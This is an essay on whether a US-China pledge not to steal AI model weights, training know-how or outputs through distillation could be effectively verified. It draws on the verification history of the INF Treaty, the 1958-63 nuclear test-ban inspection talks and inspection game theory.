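# Effective Verification and Pledges Not to Steal AI Technology

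## What a pledge not to steal AI technology would cover, and who could check it

A no-theft pledge is a state's promise not to steal AI technology from another country's companies, and not to knowingly support anyone who does. The United States and China have the most at stake. American companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google make the strongest publicly available AI models, and Chinese companies follow some months behind. The Straits Times' *AI rivalry hangs over Trump-Xi talks* (2026) gives the usual estimates of the gap. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, put it at three to six months in 2025, and earlier in 2026 the US Commerce Department placed the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leaders. Some people in the industry think the gap has nearly closed, and a thief could close it in a day by copying the right file.

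During the Cold War, American officials called a treaty "effectively verifiable" if the United States could detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond. The US-China talks of 2026 have produced no pledge on AI theft to judge by that standard, but it is possible to work out what such a pledge would have to cover and who could detect a violation.

### What a thief can take

The most valuable item is a model's weights, the file of learned numbers that makes up the trained model. Producing the weights takes months of computing on tens of thousands of specialised chips. Running the model takes far fewer, so anyone with a copy and enough chips can use it without paying to train it. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive or can be sent over a 100-megabit-per-second office connection in about 22 hours. Copying the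 file leaves the owner's original in place, and once a second copy exists, nobody can be sure that every copy has been destroyed.

Algorithmic secrets are the unpublished training methods, code and know-how behind the weights. A rival that has them can build the next model as well as the current one. An intruder can copy code, but researchers carry much of the know-how in their heads and take it with them when they change jobs. A pledge would not obviously forbid a state laboratory from hiring an engineer away from California, but it probably would forbid hiring the engineer to obtain particular documents. The drafters would have to define when recruitment becomes theft.

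Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, transfers capability without a break-in or access to the weights. The distiller signs up as a customer, sends a model a very large number of questions and trains a second model on the answers. Each question on its own looks like ordinary use.

Stolen AI chip designs take the longest to become useful, because the thief still needs a factory that can make the chips. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent judges China's effort to build its own chip industry to be "probably many years behind" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The victim may therefore have years to notice the theft.

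Those who steal AI technology vary as much as what they steal. State hackers break into networks from abroad. Intelligence services recruit employees who already have a password and a badge. Companies steal for their own benefit, and their government may have ordered the theft, approved it, ignored it or not known about it.

Theft through people can leave very little to examine. In November 2026 Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, over what *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes as a scandal with an alleged Chinese spy. The New York Times had reported a relationship between Huang and a businesswoman whom US security services suspect of being a Chinese intelligence asset. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026),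 Nvidia said its board had no reason to believe the matter had compromised national security or company secrets, and China's foreign ministry called the spying accusations groundless. If a pledge had been in force, an investigator would have had a suspicion about a person but no missing file.

Theft by companies raises a different difficulty, because a pledge binds states. In September 2026 the US government accused six Chinese companies of maliciously copying American AI products by distillation, "likely with Chinese government awareness". China's embassy in Washington had called a similar accusation in April "baseless". Even if the American statement were entirely correct, it would not show a breach, because awareness does not amount to support, and even awareness was described only as likely. A pledge that covered only governments' own actions would exclude these cases, but hardly any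 government could keep a pledge that made it answerable for everything its companies do.

### Who would do the checking

Arms control specialists distinguish between monitoring, verification, and enforcement. Monitoring is collecting data, such as satellite photographs, radar tracks, and network logs. Verification is judging from those data whether the other side has kept its word. Enforcement is what a government does if it concludes that the other side has not.

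With missiles, a government can check the other side's compliance itself. It watches the other side's territory with its own satellites, radars and signals intelligence, which treaties call national technical means, and its own analysts and ministers assess the evidence and decide what to do. With AI theft, the monitoring falls mostly to the victim, a private company. The traces of a break-in are in the company's logs or those of the firm that rents it computers, as are the traces of distillation, which show up as odd patterns among customer accounts. A government that wants to know whether another state has kept its promise has to rely on companies to look for theft, find it and report it, and a company with customers and shareholders has reasons to keep an embarrassing discovery quiet. Intelligence agencies can listen to the suspected thief, but they will often not want to reveal what they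 learn.

Verification then requires attribution, which means judging who carried out an intrusion and whether a state directed it. A company may be certain that someone copied a file but have no idea who did. Hackers route their attacks through rented computers in third countries, and a state accused of directing an intrusion can blame criminals.

A government innocent of theft would also struggle to prove it. A government suspected of hiding missiles can open the silo and show that it is empty, but China could not show that none of its agencies holds a copy of an American model without giving foreigners access to its most secret networks. Even then, a copy might be stored on an offline drive. Inspections were important to some Cold War treaties, but they would do little to clear an innocent country here. A pledge of this kind would rest on evidence from the victim's side, which the accused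 has good reason to distrust.

A government can respond to a theft with sanctions, criminal charges or retaliation in kind, but none of these recovers the stolen file. To deny the thief the benefit, the government has to restrict something else the thief needs, which for model weights is mainly chips.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026, and AI came up each time. None of the announced results includes a promise not to steal AI technology. In 2015 the two governments promised not to steal commercial secrets by hacking, which would cover some theft of AI technology, but they made no provision for verifying that promise. In July 2026 ministers from 21 Asia-Pacific economies, including the United States and China, signed a statement in Chengdu on open-source AI, meaning models that anyone may download. It calls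 for respecting "security, data protection and intellectual property rights", according to The News International's *US, China agree on open-source AI security at APEC* (2026). It would be a stretch to read this general call, in a text about software that its makers give away, as a pledge not to steal.

The May summit in Beijing produced a plan to talk. Bessent said the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices for keeping AI models out of the hands of nonstate actors, and on 19 May China's foreign ministry confirmed plans for an "intergovernmental dialogue". *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), a commentary for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, recounts both statements. The protocol touches on theft indirectly, since a criminal gang would presumably have to steal a closed model's weights to get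 them. But it concerns theft by third parties, which both governments can oppose without giving anything up.

On September 20, four days before Xi arrived at the White House, Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in Manhattan that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Bessent presented this as a communication channel and nothing like a treaty. The American side kept chip export controls out of the talks. The newspaper Nikkei had reported that the Americans also intended to raise AI-directed cyberattacks and to ask laboratories in both countries to share information about threats.

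At the summit, China and the United States established a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), a bulletin from China's state news agency, confirms both. The two countries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

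The theft of a frontier model might well count as an "incident" under the wording of Bessent's original proposal, but the White House fact sheet does not define the word, as *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) points out. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI.) An alert system also depends on governments reporting what they know, and a government that has just stolen a model will not report the theft. The victim could still use the channel to complain. This may be modestly useful, since it would let a government make an accusation privately and hear the answer before making it in public.

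In a speech before the November meeting in Shenzhen, Bessent said the dialogue would cover ways of testing advanced models before release, keeping human judgment in command, and the incident channel. The Straits Times' report of the speech does not mention theft. Bessent later said the main AI result at Shenzhen was an agreement that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), records a decision to draw up an action plan for what it calls a relationship of strategic stability. The two leaders remained some way apart on anything broader, as reflected in the headline of Euronews' report about the same day, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

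The accusation against the six companies came in the same month as the Washington summit, and Reuters listed the copying of US technology among the disputes surrounding the summit. The announced results give no sign that the leaders discussed technology theft, though they may have done so privately. Bessent said Trump and Xi did not discuss the Nvidia spying allegations in Shenzhen.

### Should theft be on the agenda?

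Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, accepts that the dialogue between the two governments will not be arms control, but thinks it could become a "crisis management mechanism" in which they define red lines. Triolo's list of issues for those red lines includes model theft, AI-enabled cyber operations, biosecurity, autonomous military escalation and the use of AI by nonstate actors.

MacCarthy and Schonander, who quote the proposal, reply that it "exceeds what can be reasonably hoped for" in the next phase of the talks. They want technical experts from both governments to meet regularly and share methods for finding and reducing a short list of risks, without trading concessions. Red lines might come eventually, after the two sides have slowly built confidence. They base their case partly on a US-China meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024, where the Americans sent a technical team, the Chinese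 sent political and foreign policy officials, and the conversation turned to politics and trade.

MacCarthy and Schonander's model for an understanding between the United States and China is the 2024 statement in which Joe Biden and Xi Jinping both affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Each side already thought this wise for its own reasons, so neither needed the other's promise or a way to verify it. The Shenzhen statement on military AI looks much the same, and on the whole the 2026 talks have gone the way MacCarthy and Schonander advised.

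Theft does not fit that model, though. A government keeps its nuclear launch decisions in human hands because it fears its own machines. Refraining from stealing a rival's AI mainly benefits the rival, so a government will want something in return and a way to know it is getting it. The talks cannot produce a no-theft pledge if they remain an exchange of best practices. If they become the bargaining that Triolo's red lines imply, each government will need a way to tell when the other has crossed one. American politics also limits what the talks can produce. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, has warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". A two-country promise that protects American companies might avoid that objection, but allowing inspectors into American laboratories would not.

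### Why counting chips does not catch thieves

Researchers have worked out in some detail how states might verify an agreement on AI. The best-known schemes all rely on the fact that inspectors can count the hardware, since training a frontier model takes an enormous number of advanced chips, which few companies can make, in buildings that draw as much power as a town. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes one such scheme, in which chips would save occasional snapshots of the model's weights during training. The developer would keep a record of the training run, and an inspector would check it against the snapshots. Governments would track chips from the factory onward so that nobody could build up a secret stock.

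Checking chip counts, power use and large training runs is a sensible way to catch a state that trains a forbidden model. These checks would miss the theft of a trained model, because the theft adds no chips, leaves data centres' power use unchanged and requires no large training run. Running the stolen model is ordinary computing. Distillation does involve training, but on a smaller scale, and a chip count shows how much computing took place, not where the training data came from.

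A very intrusive version of the scheme might do better at detecting theft. An inspector who could read the snapshots might find weights with no training history to explain them, but only if the thief ran the stolen model on declared chips and then opened the records, which a competent thief would not do. A country whose models were much better than its chips could account for would also attract suspicion, but its engineers might have found a more efficient method, which happens often.

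Chips matter more to the response, because stolen weights are of little use to someone who cannot run them at scale. In mid-November 2026 the Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced AI chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power. Bessent said afterwards that the most advanced chip China could buy under licence was still the H200, Nvidia's second tier. Measures like these would limit what a thief could do with a stolen model, even if nobody noticed the theft. But they are awkward as a penalty, because a government that has already cut off the chips has less left to threaten.

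Whether a no-theft pledge could meet the Cold War standard depends on four questions that negotiators have already faced in talks on bombs, missiles and biological weapons.

Effective verification of a pledge not to steal AI technology depends on how large a theft must be to matter. A full set of weights might be worth the whole eight-month gap, and one leaked training trick perhaps a week of it. Verification also depends on how likely the victim is to notice a theft, and how likely detection must be to deter a government from trying. Copying may take less than a day and nobody can recall the file, so it also matters how soon the victim would discover the theft and what response would be possible.

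## The INF Treaty of 1987 and the standard of effective verification

The standard of effective verification came out of an argument among American officials through the 1970s and 1980s over how much Soviet cheating could safely go undetected.

### Adequate verification in the 1970s

In the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated limits on long-range nuclear weapons. American officials called a treaty "adequately verifiable" if they had high confidence of detecting a militarily significant violation in time to respond and offset the danger (Congressional Research Service, *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, 2011). The standard tolerated undetected cheating that was too small to matter. In a paper on later talks, the Congressional Research Service (1982) explained that specialists avoided the word "verifiability" because it implied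 a certainty nobody could have. They graded adequacy by five levels of confidence, from high to very low.

The Soviet Union would not admit inspectors, so the United States had to rely on its own national technical means, and the negotiators chose limits that could be verified that way. In *The Verification Issue*, a critical paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Dewey (1987) explains that the SALT treaties counted launchers, which satellites could see, because nobody could count warheads without on-site inspection. In *The Verification of the SALT II Agreement*, the Democratic congressman Les Aspin (1979) argued that this arrangement was good enough because American surveillance could detect any Soviet attempt to gain a significant military advantage by cheating.

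The standard depended heavily on timing, because a gap in monitoring mattered less if it was shorter than the time needed to build a new missile. In 1979, after the United States had lost its electronic listening posts in Iran, the office of Jake Garn, a Republican senator, argued that nothing could replace them and that a new SALT treaty could no longer be verified. According to a press report in the CIA's files, Defense Secretary Harold Brown replied that the United States would need about a year to regain the ability to verify adequately, while the Soviet Union would need several years to complete any programme that might violate the treaty.

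### The Reagan administration's objection

Ronald Reagan's officials thought "adequate" verification was too lenient. They believed the Soviet Union had shown that it would break treaty provisions even when it gained no military advantage. They also thought a government that broke its treaties at will would harm the United States politically, so the United States should be able to detect small violations and respond to them. They called their standard "effective verification".

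Paul Nitze gave the standard its best-known wording. He had led the American delegation when talks on medium-range missiles opened in 1981, and by 1987 was advising Reagan on arms control. A week after Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty on December 8, 1987, Nitze defended it at the National Press Club in Washington. A declassified CIA file, *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988), contains the text. Nitze said the purpose of verification was to make sure that the other side had not exceeded the limits "in any militarily significant way", and to detect any such violation in time to respond. In the Senate hearings, he added that a timely response would "deny the other side the benefit of the violation". David Hafemeister, a physicist who had worked on arms control treaties for the Senate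 Foreign Relations Committee, quotes this phrase in *Presidential Report to the Congress* (2005).

Nitze's definition is hard to tell apart from the one it replaced. Both definitions use military significance as the threshold and set the same deadline, and Nitze's leaves out the small political violations that had supposedly made a new standard necessary. The Congressional Research Service describes effective verification as covering violations that call only for a political response, but observes that officials testifying for a treaty made the two standards sound much alike. It cites the example of Nitze, who told senators in 1988 that the United States could have high, though not perfect, confidence of noticing any militarily meaningful deployment.

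Others read the term differently. Dewey took "effective" to be the stricter test and to mean an emphasis on inspections inside the other country. Henry Hyde, the senior Republican on the House intelligence committee, thought the administration had lowered the standard. In *The SS-23 Issue*, Hyde (1990) complained that the government was now content to discover a violation that threatened the overall military balance in time to prevent a shift in that balance. Secretary of State James Baker tried to settle the matter in 1992 by repeating Nitze's definition to the Senate and adding that verification should also reveal patterns of marginal violations that posed no immediate risk.

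For a no-theft pledge, Nitze's wording would allow the United States to miss the theft of a training script as long as it could catch the theft of a whole model. Baker's wording would also require it to detect a series of small thefts.

### What the treaty's checks covered

The INF Treaty covered missiles that a crew could drive away and hide. The Soviet Union had begun deploying one such missile, the three-warhead SS-20, in the late 1970s. Reagan proposed in 1981 that both sides give up these missiles, but the talks then stalled for years. In April 1987 Soviet negotiators presented a draft that accepted inspections on Soviet soil, according to a history on the Federation of American Scientists website. The final treaty banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. It required the Soviet Union to destroy 1,846 missiles and the United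 States 846.

Each government first gave the other an inventory of its missiles and a list of the sites where it had built, repaired, tested, deployed or stored them. The Soviet list had 128 sites and the American list 30. Inspectors then visited the sites to check the inventory, watched the missiles being destroyed and came back to confirm that each site had closed. For 13 years after the treaty took effect, either side could also carry out a limited number of short-notice inspections. Once an inspection team had landed and named a site from the list, the host had nine hours to take the team there.

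The treaty had separate rules for factories. The plant at Votkinsk, near the Urals, had assembled the SS-20 and was still assembling the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. The two missiles had very similar first stages, so thirty American inspectors could live at the plant and use scales, measuring equipment and X-ray images to check everything leaving the gates that was large enough to be a missile. They could also open a missile's canister for inspection eight times a year. Soviet inspectors had the same rights at a plant in Magna, Utah. The Soviet Union also agreed to open the garages at SS-25 bases on request, up to six times a year for the first three years, so that American satellites could photograph what was parked there.

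None of these checks would find a missile in an undeclared warehouse. Bryan Smith (2020), who had worked for Reagan's chief verification expert, writes in *Verification After the New START Treaty* that inspectors at the factory counted declared missiles, while satellites and other national technical means had to find hidden ones.

The Reagan administration had once wanted the right to inspect any place in the Soviet Union at any time. American intelligence officials, military officers and weapons developers then pointed out that Soviet inspectors would have the same right in the United States. In November 1987 an American official in Geneva proposed a compromise in which each side would keep a secret list of sites it could refuse to open. Soviet inspectors could visit other places, and the official gave the example of a factory that made Froot Loops breakfast cereal. The Soviet negotiator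 dismissed the idea, and the Americans settled for inspections at an agreed list of sites.

The negotiators also had to make evidence believable to both sides, which would be a problem with AI theft too. Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories, had worked for years on sensors that the United States could leave on Soviet soil. In the simplest design, a computer splits a sensor's output into blocks and scrambles the first with a secret key. It combines the result with the second block, scrambles that, and repeats this through the last block. The final result is a short code that depends on every bit of the data, so anyone who alters the data without the key will produce a mismatch. The Soviet Union could read the data, but because the Americans held the key, it could accuse them of forging it. Simmons later proposed bringing in a third party so that neither government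 could forge or disown a record alone.

An AI company could protect its network logs in a similar way. This would show that nobody had edited the logs after the computer recorded them, but not who was behind an intrusion.

### Why a few hidden missiles would not matter

Nitze admitted at the Press Club that the Soviet Union might hide some missiles. The defence of the treaty depended on what the Soviet Union could do with those missiles afterwards.

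If the Soviet army had kept 50 SS-20s in a warehouse and wanted to rely on them in a war, it would have had to fire one now and then to check that the ageing stock still worked. Crews would have needed practice in driving the launchers and preparing a launch, and the missiles would have needed bases with maintenance equipment. Nitze argued that the United States could detect all of these activities, so the Soviet Union could either carry them out and get caught or leave the missiles in the warehouse and trust them less each year. *INF Treaty Safeguards Unprecedented* (Belcher, 1988), in The Washington Times, reported his Senate testimony of January 28, 1988, in which he said a secret force would be costly and risky to keep, with "steadily decreasing reliability".

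The total ban made this argument much stronger. If the treaty had allowed each side 100 missiles, an American analyst who saw an SS-20 on a road would have had to work out whether it was the 101st. With a limit of zero, one test flight or one missile in the open would prove a violation.

The argument was weaker in the short run, because a missile that worked in 1987 would probably still work in 1988. The loss of reliability protected Europe only after some years. The SS-25, which was legal, could also have served as cover, because its launchers and bases closely resembled those of the SS-20 and crews could have practised on it. The treaty's drafters had seen this danger, so they put inspectors at Votkinsk and had the garages opened.

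### How many SS-20s were there?

The argument also assumed that the hidden force would be small, but American intelligence agencies disagreed about its size. The Soviet Union declared 650 SS-20s. The CIA and the State Department's intelligence bureau had estimated 550 to 600, and raised their figure to 700 after the declaration. The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency estimated 1,000 to 1,200. A draft of the joint annual estimate put the number at 950, according to the New York City Tribune, which would have left 300 missiles undeclared, able to carry 900 warheads at three per missile.

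Dewey explains that the agencies inferred the number of missiles from satellite photographs of canisters and the garages that housed the launchers. Estimates of the number of spare missiles per launcher ranged from one to five. The Tribune reported that most internal American assessments concluded that the United States had very little ability to find a mobile missile that the Soviet Union wanted to hide.

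Jesse Helms, the Republican senator who led the opposition, accused the administration of falsifying its figures. The Tribune's sources described a meeting at which Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff asked the Defense Intelligence Agency's director, Leonard Perroots, to lower the estimate. Perroots refused, saying no new intelligence justified a change. Nitze told Helms that the Soviet figures were generally within the range of American estimates. This was true, but the range was so wide that falling within it did little to confirm the Soviet figures.

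By May 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 654 SS-20s, close to the number it had declared. A presidential report to Congress in 1993 listed the known violations of the treaty. Hafemeister's review of that list mentions no secret stock of SS-20s. Most of the violations were procedural, such as missiles parked just outside a site's boundary. The CIA's estimate therefore looks more accurate than the Pentagon's in hindsight, although a list of known violations cannot rule out an undiscovered one.

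The United States did miss a smaller missile, the SS-23, which had a range of about 500 kilometres and was banned by the treaty. Washington learned that East Germany had SS-23s only in early 1990, when East Germany announced that it was destroying them. The Soviet Union had transferred 72 of the missiles two years before signing the treaty, 24 each to East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria, according to the Arms Control Association's *Bulgaria, Slovakia Still Hold SS 23s* (1997). The Soviet Union had declared 239 SS-23s of its own, so the undeclared missiles added almost a third to that number. Hyde wrote that American intelligence had "no inkling" of them and would not have found out if the East European governments had not opened up.

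It is unclear whether the transfers broke the treaty. The three countries had not signed it, and the American negotiators had not asked about such arrangements, partly because they did not want to discuss similar missiles in West Germany. The United States eventually found that the Soviet Union had negotiated in bad faith. It also found that the Soviet Union had probably violated the treaty's elimination rules, because it had not disposed of re-entry vehicles, the casings that carry the warheads, in the required way.

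Seventy-two short-range missiles did not change the balance in Europe, so the case does not refute Nitze's claim about militarily significant forces, but it counts against the claim that the United States would see the supporting activity. Hyde described some of the East German missiles as combat ready, which implies crews and maintenance, yet American intelligence had overlooked them. The missiles were in countries where the treaty gave inspectors no rights and where analysts were not looking. A government that stole an AI model could likewise run it in a third country.

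### The critics who expected no response

Some opponents thought detection was the wrong issue to debate. Robin Ranger, a scholar at the Heritage Foundation, argued that Washington would detect Soviet violations and do nothing about them. In *A Positive Compliance Regime for the INF Treaty*, Ranger (1987) quotes the strategist Fred Iklé's 1961 warning that a cheater fears the victim's reaction more than discovery, and that democratic governments may find it politically hard to react. Ranger cited a contemporary example, a Soviet radar that broke an earlier treaty. When asked what the United States was doing about the radar, Secretary of State George Shultz replied that Washington told the Soviets it was a violation.

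Ranger also gave an example in which the evidence was very strong. In 1936 the Italian cruiser Gorizia put into the British dockyard at Gibraltar for repairs after an explosion. The British measured the ship and found it at least 10 percent over the 10,000 tons allowed by the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. A government committee considered a protest but dropped it, because Britain was trying to improve relations with Italy and wanted its signature on a new naval treaty. An American president negotiating trade with Beijing might have a similar reason to keep quiet about a stolen model.

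Ranger proposed settling the response in advance. The United States would stop destroying its own missiles unless the president certified that the Soviet Union was complying and two-thirds of the Senate agreed. Congress had set a precedent in the 1930s by authorising new battleships on condition that another treaty member started building first. Franklin Roosevelt found that one had, and the United States built two battleships.

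Nitze's definition does not address this objection, because it requires that a government have enough time to respond but not the will to do so. The Congressional Research Service likewise distinguishes judging a treaty verifiable from predicting that the United States would act on a violation. The problem outlasted the Cold War. *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions* (Ifft, 2014), which looks back over half a century of arms control, calls effective response probably the weakest part of verification and cites North Korea, Iraq and Iran.

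The INF Treaty came into force on June 1, 1988, and ended in August 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile.

### Would a thief have to show stolen weights?

Nitze's argument would be very useful for a no-theft pledge if it worked for model weights. The United States could miss the theft and still be safe, as long as the thief had to do something visible before gaining much from the weights.

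Testing a stolen model produces little that outsiders could detect. A thief can do it by asking the model questions in a locked room, whereas a missile test crosses hundreds of kilometres of sky. Eight of Nvidia's H200 chips fit in a single server and have 141 gigabytes of memory each, enough to hold the one-terabyte model described earlier. The server draws roughly ten kilowatts, too little for a satellite to detect. Training the operators is just as easy to hide, since engineers who already run their own country's models would need little practice with a stolen one.

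The closest equivalent to a missile base is a large computing cluster. A government that wanted millions of people to use the stolen model, or thousands of copies of it to work on research, would need many chips. Satellites can see large data centres and the power lines that feed them, so Nitze's reasoning works best here. But the INF Treaty banned all SS-20s, whereas a no-theft pledge would let China run as many of its own models as it liked. A data centre running a stolen model looks the same from above as one running a Chinese model. The Votkinsk inspectors had a similar problem telling the SS-20 from the SS-25, but they could X-ray the canister. The equivalent for AI would be to examine the weights on another country's servers, which neither government is likely to allow.

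The United States can at least estimate from outside how much computing power a thief has, and therefore how widely the thief could use a stolen model. This limit on use is not very reassuring if a small share of a country's chips is enough to do harm.

Selling the model would be riskier for the thief. If a company offered it to the public, the American owner could sign up as a customer, ask it questions and look for patterns in the answers that match its own model's. If the company published the weights, the owner could compare them directly with its own. A careful thief would train the model further to disguise it, or use its answers to train a different one.

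Military and intelligence uses can stay hidden more easily. An intelligence agency could use a stolen model on a closed network to search foreign software for security flaws. It would need a modest number of chips and no customers. The victims might eventually notice the break-ins that followed, but they would not learn from them which model had found the flaws. A few servers might give the agency a significant advantage, whereas 50 untested missiles in a warehouse would have given the Soviet army very little.

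A hidden missile becomes less reliable every year, but a stolen model file can be copied ten years later without any loss. The model does lose value as better ones appear. With China about eight months behind, it might build an equally good model itself within the year, so most of the advantage from the theft would come in those eight months. China can start using the stolen model on the first day, and if it helps Chinese engineers build their next model faster, some of the benefit will last after the stolen one is obsolete.

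Harold Brown could accept a year without good monitoring in 1979 because a Soviet missile programme took several years. A year's delay in discovering stolen weights would be longer than the American lead in AI. The United States therefore could not wait for a thief's later behaviour to reveal the theft. It would have to detect the copying inside the company's network as it happened, or very soon afterwards.

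## The test-ban talks of 1958 to 1963 and how likely detection must be to deter

No company will catch every intruder, but governments might still keep a no-theft pledge if they thought they were too likely to be caught breaking it. A short calculation shows roughly how likely detection must be. Mathematicians studied this problem in the early 1960s, while the United States and the Soviet Union were arguing over how many inspections a ban on underground nuclear tests would need.

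### Why a test ban needed inspections

By the mid-1950s fear of radioactive fallout had turned many people against nuclear tests. In the summer of 1958 scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva to work out whether a country could secretly break a test ban. Explosions in the air or the sea were fairly easy to detect from their sound, radio waves or debris. An underground explosion that contains its debris sends out only seismic waves, as an earthquake does.

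*Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) describes one method the scientists accepted for telling explosions from earthquakes. An explosion pushes outward in every direction, so its first wave should lift the ground at every distant station, while the first wave from an earthquake should make the ground drop at some of them. The scientists had data from only one contained underground nuclear test, a 1.7-kiloton explosion in Nevada in 1957.

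They recommended a network of 160 to 170 control posts and ten ships. William Penney, who led the British delegation, thought the network would identify 90 percent of earthquakes as strong as a five-kiloton explosion. Inspectors would have to visit the sites of the other 10 percent, which the Soviet scientists estimated at 20 a year and the Americans at 100.

Verification soon looked harder. In January 1959 American diplomats told their Soviet counterparts that, based on new tests in Nevada, perhaps ten to fifteen times as many earthquakes as previously estimated would match an explosion of a given size. American scientists also calculated that a country could muffle a test by a factor of 100 or more if it set off the bomb in a huge underground cavity. According to the National Academies' *Nuclear Test Bans*, the Soviet delegation dismissed these findings as attempts to prevent an agreement.

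James Fisk, who had led the American scientists in Geneva, sent the new Kennedy administration a panel's findings in March 1961. *Letter from Fisk to McCloy, March 21* reported that the panel knew of no way to identify an underground nuclear explosion from its seismic signals alone. Stations could recognise some events as earthquakes, but all others remained suspect. The panel expected the completed network to leave 30 to 60 events a year unidentified in the Soviet Union above magnitude 4.75, or about 20 kilotons, and 130 to 180 above the five-kiloton level. The true numbers could be half or double these. Inspectors would have to search 200 to 500 square kilometres for each event, and the panel could not estimate how often they would find a hidden test.

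### Seven inspections or three

In early 1960 the United States proposed banning underground tests above magnitude 4.75, with about 20 inspections a year. In April 1961 it asked for 12 to 20, depending on the number of unidentified events. The Soviet Union offered three. Its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, considered any more than that to be spying, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*.

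A misunderstanding in late 1962 made matters worse. The American negotiator Arthur Dean talked informally with a Soviet deputy foreign minister, without an interpreter. The Soviets came away believing the United States would accept two to four inspections, and Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy to agree. Dean insisted that the figure had been eight to ten. The United States later came down to seven, while the Soviet Union stayed at three.

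Some participants thought five inspections was the obvious compromise. Kennedy faced opposition from the military, the weapons laboratories and Congress to further concessions, and Khrushchev told Western visitors that persuading colleagues to accept three had used up his political influence. The two sides also disagreed about how many automatic seismic stations to put in each country and what inspectors could do when they arrived.

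*The politics of verification*, a chapter from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describes both the American demands and the Soviet resistance as partly bargaining postures. But the Soviet fear of espionage had a real basis, because information that shows whether a country is keeping a treaty can also help an enemy aim missiles at it. The Soviet negotiator Semyon Tsarapkin compared the Western approach to arguing over mothballs for a bearskin while the bear was still in the woods.

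A rough calculation shows what the two sides were arguing about. Suppose one of 60 unidentified events in a year is a bomb test and inspectors choose sites at random. Seven inspections would give them a 12 percent chance of visiting the right one, and three would give them a 5 percent chance. Even 20 would give them only one chance in three. Real inspectors would do better by following intelligence reports, but they might also visit the right site and find nothing.

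Fisk's panel listed the degree of control that would "deter" a violator among the matters policymakers had to weigh, but called it a judgment and left it out of the technical report. The panel therefore did not assess in that report whether a 12 percent risk would have stopped the Soviet Union from testing.

In July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew the offer of three inspections. Negotiators then took ten days to agree on the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Each government could check compliance with its national technical means. Underground tests remained legal, and over the next three decades six countries carried out more than 1,500 of them, about one a week. Richards and Zavales judge that by the late 1960s seismologists could monitor a full ban as well as the United States had wanted in 1963.

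The drafters of a no-theft pledge could make the same choice and cover only theft that a victim is likely to detect. They might ban the copying of model weights but leave out the know-how in employees' heads. The test ban suggests that governments would then put more effort into recruiting those employees.

### Inspection games

The shortage of inspections gave mathematicians a well-defined problem. Melvin Dresher studied it at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute that worked for the military. In *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, Dresher (1962) considered an inspector who could examine only a fixed number of events in a series, such as seismic events under a test ban. The violator knows how many inspections are left and chooses when to cheat, so the problem differs from ordinary statistical sampling, which assumes that nobody is trying to fool the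 statistician.

The smallest version has two events and one inspection. Suppose an undetected violation is worth 1 to the violator and getting caught is worth -1. If the inspector always examines the first event, the violator waits and cheats safely at the second. If the inspector always saves the inspection, the violator cheats at the first. The inspector does best by examining the first event with probability one third. A violator who cheats at the first event then escapes detection two times in three and is caught one time in three, for an average gain of one third. A violator who waits finds the inspection already used one time in three and can then cheat safely, which also gives an average gain of one third.

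*Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) gives a general solution that applies to the test-ban numbers. With seven inspections for 60 events, the inspector should examine the first event with a probability of about 11 percent. The violator can still expect to gain about 77 percent of the value of an undetected violation.

In 1966 the mathematician Michael Maschler found that an inspector could do better by announcing the odds of inspection in advance. An inspector who expects the other side to behave is tempted to save the inspection for later. The other side can foresee this and may sometimes cheat. A binding public commitment removes the temptation, and in Maschler's model the other side then obeys the rules for as long as any inspections remain. In *On the Inspection Game*, Ferguson and Melolidakis think it reasonable to assume that in arms control the inspector can announce a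 strategy and the potential violator cannot.

Others later applied these models to tax audits, fare evasion and pollution. In *Inspection Games* (1995), Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir trace the field to the arms control problems of the 1960s. They treat Maschler's idea, which they call leadership, as a natural part of the field.

An AI company has a similar problem with suspicious events on its network, most of which have innocent causes. It doesn't need a foreign government's permission to investigate them, so it can look into as many as its staff can handle. It could also adopt Maschler's idea by committing to thoroughly investigate a random share of minor alerts.

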